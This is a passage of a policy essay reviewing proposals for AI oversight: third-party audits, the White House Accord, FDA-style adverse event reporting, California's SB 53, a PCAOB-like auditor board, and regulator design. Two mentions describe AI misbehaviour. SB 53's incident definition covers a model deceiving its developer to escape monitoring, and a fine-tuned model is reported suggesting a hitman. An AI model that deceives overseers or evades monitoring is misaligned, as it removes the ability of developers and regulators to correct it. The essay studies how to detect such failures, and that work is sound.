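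This is a good argument against having civil servants conduct every audit, but a much weaker one against taking the choice of auditor away from the company. In Gujarat, private firms did the measuring under both systems. The reform needed someone to assign them, a fund to pay them from, and a small team to repeat some of the work. The authors suggest a public board to inspect private auditors, like the one for accountants, but an inspected auditor can still want to please the client who pays. New York's experience is discouraging for both ideas, because its officials missed most of the problems in 32 audits.

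### Six companies and a deadline

Six of the largest AI developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported that month in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026.

Because the companies hire the auditors, the Accord starts with the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The problem may even be harder here, because an auditor with hundreds of clients can lose one without much harm, but few companies build the most advanced models, and a firm that specialises in auditing them will depend heavily on each. The authors' main objection to public involvement, that there would be too many systems to manage, is also much weaker here because the Accord covers only six companies.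 All six could pay into a common fund, and a government office could assign six auditors without having to train any.

Auditors' access will depend largely on their contracts. An auditor who reads only the documents a company selects is in much the same position as HireVue's auditor. To check a claim that a model cannot help build weapons, an auditor would need access to the model with its safeguards off and to the company's unpublished tests. The contracts also need to settle whether the company can edit the findings and who else may read them.

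Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so firms may have to agree on the scope of an audit before they know what it should check. New York also required audits before working out what they should contain. Internal controls are still realistic to audit. Guha and colleagues describe a similar approach in cybersecurity, SOC 2, in which the auditor checks that a company has rigorous procedures and follows them. This kind of audit can still work when the technology changes, and it doesn't require agreement on a definition of fairness. But a company can follow a weak procedure perfectly, so the audit's value depends heavily on how demanding the minimum standards are.

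Outsiders will also need to be able to read the audit standards. In August 2026, before the Accord, the White House declined to publish a framework for evaluating AI models that it had reviewed with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" (Fortune, 2026). Companies and officials may have good reasons to keep some tests private, since a published test is easier to game. But if the standards for the Accord's audits also stay private, customers will not know what a company had to do to pass.

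## What do the authors want governments to do first?

Officials often know little more than customers do. Hadfield (2026) observes in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that most of what governments know about the newest models is what companies have chosen to disclose. Guha and colleagues think this lack of information causes a lot of bad regulation. An official who learns about risks from industry can't easily tell whether a proposed rule fits the harm, or whether the company proposing it mainly wants to keep rivals out. Guha and colleagues note in the brief that 158 organisations lobbied on AI in 2022, up from 30 in 2017.

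They therefore want governments to start by learning more, with roughly the staff governments already have. A public adverse event reporting system would collect reports of harm from AI products in use. Private auditors, overseen by a public body, would check companies' claims. Congress would strengthen the agencies that already regulate AI instead of creating one super-regulator. When two values conflict, legislators would decide openly which matters more, because engineers can't make that choice for them.

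### Reports of harm after release

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues set out how a reporting system like that of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could work for AI. The FDA takes reports of side effects from manufacturers, doctors and patients, because a clinical trial with a few thousand people can miss a reaction that affects one patient in 50,000.

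Testing before release can miss rare failures, just as a trial can. Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer once in a million conversations. A developer who tries 10,000 typical conversations has about a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If the public then has 100 million conversations with it every day, it will give about 100 dangerous answers a day. Testers can improve their odds by deliberately trying to cause failures, but they have to guess where to look.

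The model people use may also differ from the one the developer tested. Other companies adapt models for their own products, which can unintentionally weaken safeguards or change behaviour. Hadfield gives the example of a model that was trained further on insecure computer code and learned to write it, but also suggested hiring a hitman to someone unhappy with their spouse.

Gailmard and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems in health, transport and digital security. They conclude that a reporting system for AI should start with a short list of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious behaviour that emerges in a model. The brief had suggested a much wider range, from a mistaken diagnosis to the generation of a pathogen. A broad definition brings in more information, but it can overwhelm an agency with trivial or inconsistent reports.

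Developers would have to report severe events, since they know most about how their models fail. Everyone else, including companies that build on a model and members of the public, could voluntarily report both severe events and lesser harms. Voluntary reports alone tend to be too few and too incomplete. The AI Incident Database already collects reports of AI failures, but companies have no legal duty to contribute, and its founder now thinks the effort is "likely at an impasse" unless companies' lawyers and engineers work together better.

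Developers also need a reason to report honestly, because a report might lead to a lawsuit or an investigation. Gailmard and colleagues suggest protecting companies from punishment if they report promptly and were not wilfully negligent. They borrow the idea from aviation, where pilots who report their own mistakes to a system run by NASA get some protection against losing their licences. An AI company has more to lose than a pilot, so it isn't clear that the same approach would work.

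Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), which summarises a related brief by Gailmard, Spence and Ho, compares AI with social media. Social media platforms had no duty to monitor or report harm systematically, and policymakers reacted only after crises such as the one over mental health. I think this example weakens the case for the narrow design, because a slow change in teenagers' moods is not an event that anyone can report, and a short list of severe incidents would have missed it.

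### One report, from start to finish

In an invented case, a hospital summarises patients' notes with software that a small company has built on a large developer's model. One summary gives a patient's daily dose of blood thinner as 10 milligrams instead of 1. A doctor relies on it, and the patient ends up in intensive care.

A nurse compares the summary with the original notes and fills in a public form, though she isn't required to. The software company tells the developer, which finds from its logs that the errors began after a recent update to the model. If the list of severe events includes serious injury, the developer must also report, and can add technical details that the nurse couldn't see. Gailmard and colleagues don't set a reporting deadline, but their examples range from one day for self-driving car crashes to 72 hours for cyberattacks.

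A central office links the two reports and sends them to the FDA, which already handles faults in medical devices. The office also finds two reports from pharmacies whose software uses the same model. Neither the hospital nor the pharmacies could have seen this pattern alone. The developer fixes the model, and the office publishes an anonymised account so that other developers can look for the same fault. If the software turns out not to count as a medical device, Congress learns from the case that there is a gap in the FDA's powers.

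This could go wrong at several points. The nurse might assume the doctor misread the notes. Three errors would also be little evidence of how dangerous the model is, because the error rate would be one in 10,000 if the model had written 30,000 summaries but one in 10 million if it had written 30 million. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that officials need usage figures to interpret reports. The developer has those figures, so a reporting law would probably have to require developers to report them too.

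The short list limits how many reports developers must send, but not how many voluntary ones arrive, and a popular chatbot could generate many complaints. Gailmard and colleagues want regular reviews of the criteria and help from universities. They point to RADAR, a project in which academics have investigated drug reactions since 1998. It found dangers in cancer drugs and blood thinners that trials had missed, and did so faster than the FDA alone. RADAR shows that outsiders can analyse reports well, but it leaves open who would sort through thousands of bad ones.

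I also doubt that the system would be as cheap and quick as the authors suggest. Gailmard and colleagues call the federal cybersecurity agency's budget of just under $3 billion "relatively modest", but the government's AI Safety Institute had $10 million in 2024. An AI system would need only a fraction of the cybersecurity agency's budget, because that agency does far more than read reports, but $10 million is only about 0.3% of it. Congress told the cybersecurity agency in 2022 to make companies report serious cyberattacks, and the agency was still finishing the rules when the paper appeared in 2025.

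### What California adopted

California has gone further than Congress. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models, and asked a group of experts for advice. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended adverse event reporting, along with more transparency, outside risk assessment and whistleblower protection. Six of the eleven people who wrote *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* worked on the California report. Cuéllar co-led it, Ho and Liang advised, and Bommasani, Gailmard and Raji helped write it.

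In September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53, a law built on similar ideas. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. When these developers release a new model of that size, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. They can remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish.

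Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority. The definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which roughly means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage. It also covers injuries or deaths caused by the theft of a model or the loss of control of one. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts too, even if nobody is hurt, as long as it happens outside a test and makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

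SB 53 therefore very strictly follows Gailmard's advice to start with severe events. The hospital's dosing error would not qualify. The public can also report incidents, but only of the same severe kinds, so the state will learn little from these reports about ordinary failures in medicine or hiring.

The reports are also exempt from public records requests, and from 2027 the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. This may make companies more candid, but it prevents the kind of outside checking that exposed gaps in the federal inventory. California's technology department must review the law's definitions every year, which should help keep its computing threshold current. Guha and colleagues warned that thresholds of this kind would go out of date.

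### A board to inspect the auditors

SB 53 doesn't require an outside audit. Guha and colleagues want public supervision of third-party audits, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created this five-member nonprofit board in 2002, after the Enron fraud, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees it. Accounting firms that audit companies listed on American stock markets must register with the board, follow its auditing standards and let its staff inspect their work. The board inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years, publishes its findings, and can fine auditors.

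Several studies suggest that inspections improve audits. In a 2016 study that Guha and colleagues cite, Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors in countries that allowed the board's inspections with auditors in countries that blocked them. The auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might fail, reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and had clients that manipulated their earnings less. This is good evidence because governments largely determined which auditors faced inspection.

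Critics reply that inspectors still find a lot of bad work. Guha and colleagues report an expected deficiency rate of 40% for 2022, meaning that in two of every five inspected audits, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The client's accounts may still have been correct. Inspectors also choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

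The rate has since fallen sharply. PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) gives the figures for all firms in 2023 and 2024, and Jha's *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (2026) gives the latest figures. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) gives the figures for the "Big Four", the largest accounting firms.

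| Inspection year | All firms | Big Four |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% (expected) | 26% |
| 2023 | 46% | 26% |
| 2024 | 39% | 20% |
| 2025 | 23% | 8% |

The improvement came while the board was in political trouble. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished it, though the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The board brought 37 disciplinary cases against auditors in 2025, down from 51, and its fines fell by half to about $17.6 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

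The CLS Blue Sky Blog article asks whether auditors improved or inspectors became more lenient. Ernst & Young's rate dropped from 28% to 5% in a year, and the article puts the odds of this happening by chance at 1 in 6,000. It suspects political pressure but acknowledges that this is speculative. The board's chair says staff are still working out what caused the improvement.

For AI, I think the political trouble matters more than the old 40% rate. A board that finds many faults may be doing its job, but it can stop finding them if its members and budget depend on the government of the day. A board for AI auditors would also have to write the missing auditing standards. It could at least start with the six companies in the White House Accord, a small workload compared with the more than 800 audits the accounting board reviewed in 2022.

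### One new agency or many old ones

Guha and colleagues are much less keen on a new AI agency. Existing agencies already cover uses such as medical devices, self-driving cars and hiring. A new one would have to take over some of their powers or negotiate with all of them, and it would know less about medicine or employment than they do. Any good engineers it hired might come from those agencies. Guha and colleagues cite the Department of Homeland Security, whose creation made coordination between agencies harder, according to many people, including some of its former officials.

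This argument is convincing for a hiring program, which employment regulators can understand better than a general AI agency could. It is weaker for a model that can screen job applicants, summarise medical notes and help with a cyberattack, because without someone responsible for the model, each agency would see only the failures in its own field. Hadfield points out that governments regulate electricity itself as well as the appliances that use it.

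In July 2023 two of the article's authors, Cuéllar and Hadfield, joined the publisher Tim O'Reilly in proposing a national registry of the most advanced models. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how they trained a model, how they tested it and what risks they knew of. Businesses would face penalties for buying an unregistered model, so suspending a registration would work as an off switch. Hadfield hopes the registry could grow into a regulator if the evidence showed a need for one. The brief also supports "lightweight registration" as a complement to adverse event reporting, though it doesn't mention an off switch.

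Members of Congress now want to start by creating a regulator. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer describes three proposals, none of them yet law. Each would put a frontier AI regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system by requiring approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some harms that their models cause unintentionally.

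These are not quite the super-regulator that the authors warned against. A regulator for frontier models could leave hiring software and medical devices to the agencies that already handle them, so there would be less to fight over. It would still need scarce engineers, and most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect for 18 months. But the cyberattack reporting rule took longer, so delay is not a good reason to prefer the authors' approach.

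Any power to block models also requires someone to decide how much danger justifies using it. Guha and colleagues want Congress to make choices like this itself rather than leave them to companies and officials. Companies have an interest in the answer, and courts may overturn officials' decisions, since the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that judges should stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. The authors admit that Congress may fail to agree on the details and pass nothing, as it has with privacy for a decade. That risk is a decent reason for a legislator to keep a bill vague.

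### Should protection wait for evidence?

Bommasani, Cuéllar and Ho co-signed a 2025 article in *Science* that called for "science- and evidence-based AI policy". Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticise this kind of appeal in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They value evidence, but they argue that demanding too much of it before acting leads governments to neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. AI companies also do much of the relevant research and can choose which results to publish. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and oil companies in the 1980s called for more proof partly to delay regulation.

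Gailmard and co-authors reasonably reply that their first steps are themselves regulation. A company that must report a serious incident can no longer choose whether to tell the government, and an independent auditor can look for problems the company would prefer to ignore. Casper and colleagues similarly say the first aim of AI regulation should be to bring out evidence about risks, and their 15 suggested goals include incident reporting, registration and independent risk assessment.

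This reply is weaker against people who want mandatory audits before release, because a report of harm usually requires someone to be harmed first. Gailmard and colleagues also include reports of near misses, which help, but some disasters might happen without anyone recognising a near miss beforehand.

The history of drug regulation supports the people who want earlier checks. In 1937 more than 100 Americans died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine nobody had tested for safety. Gailmard and colleagues use this story to explain the origin of adverse event reporting. But Congress responded in 1938 by making companies show that a drug was safe before selling it, and it didn't require them to report side effects until 1962. Today the FDA uses those reports to catch problems that earlier checks missed. Aircraft also need government approval before they carry passengers. Gailmard and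 colleagues describe AI reporting as a complement to testing before release, but no federal law yet requires that testing for AI models in general.

Cars are a better precedent for the authors' proposal. American carmakers certify their own vehicles without waiting for official approval, and the government relies heavily on defect reports, followed by recalls. This can work because a faulty brake usually causes crashes one at a time, so regulators have a chance to notice the pattern and act. The hospital's dosing error is a similar kind of fault, but if a model helped someone release a pathogen, a recall would come too late.
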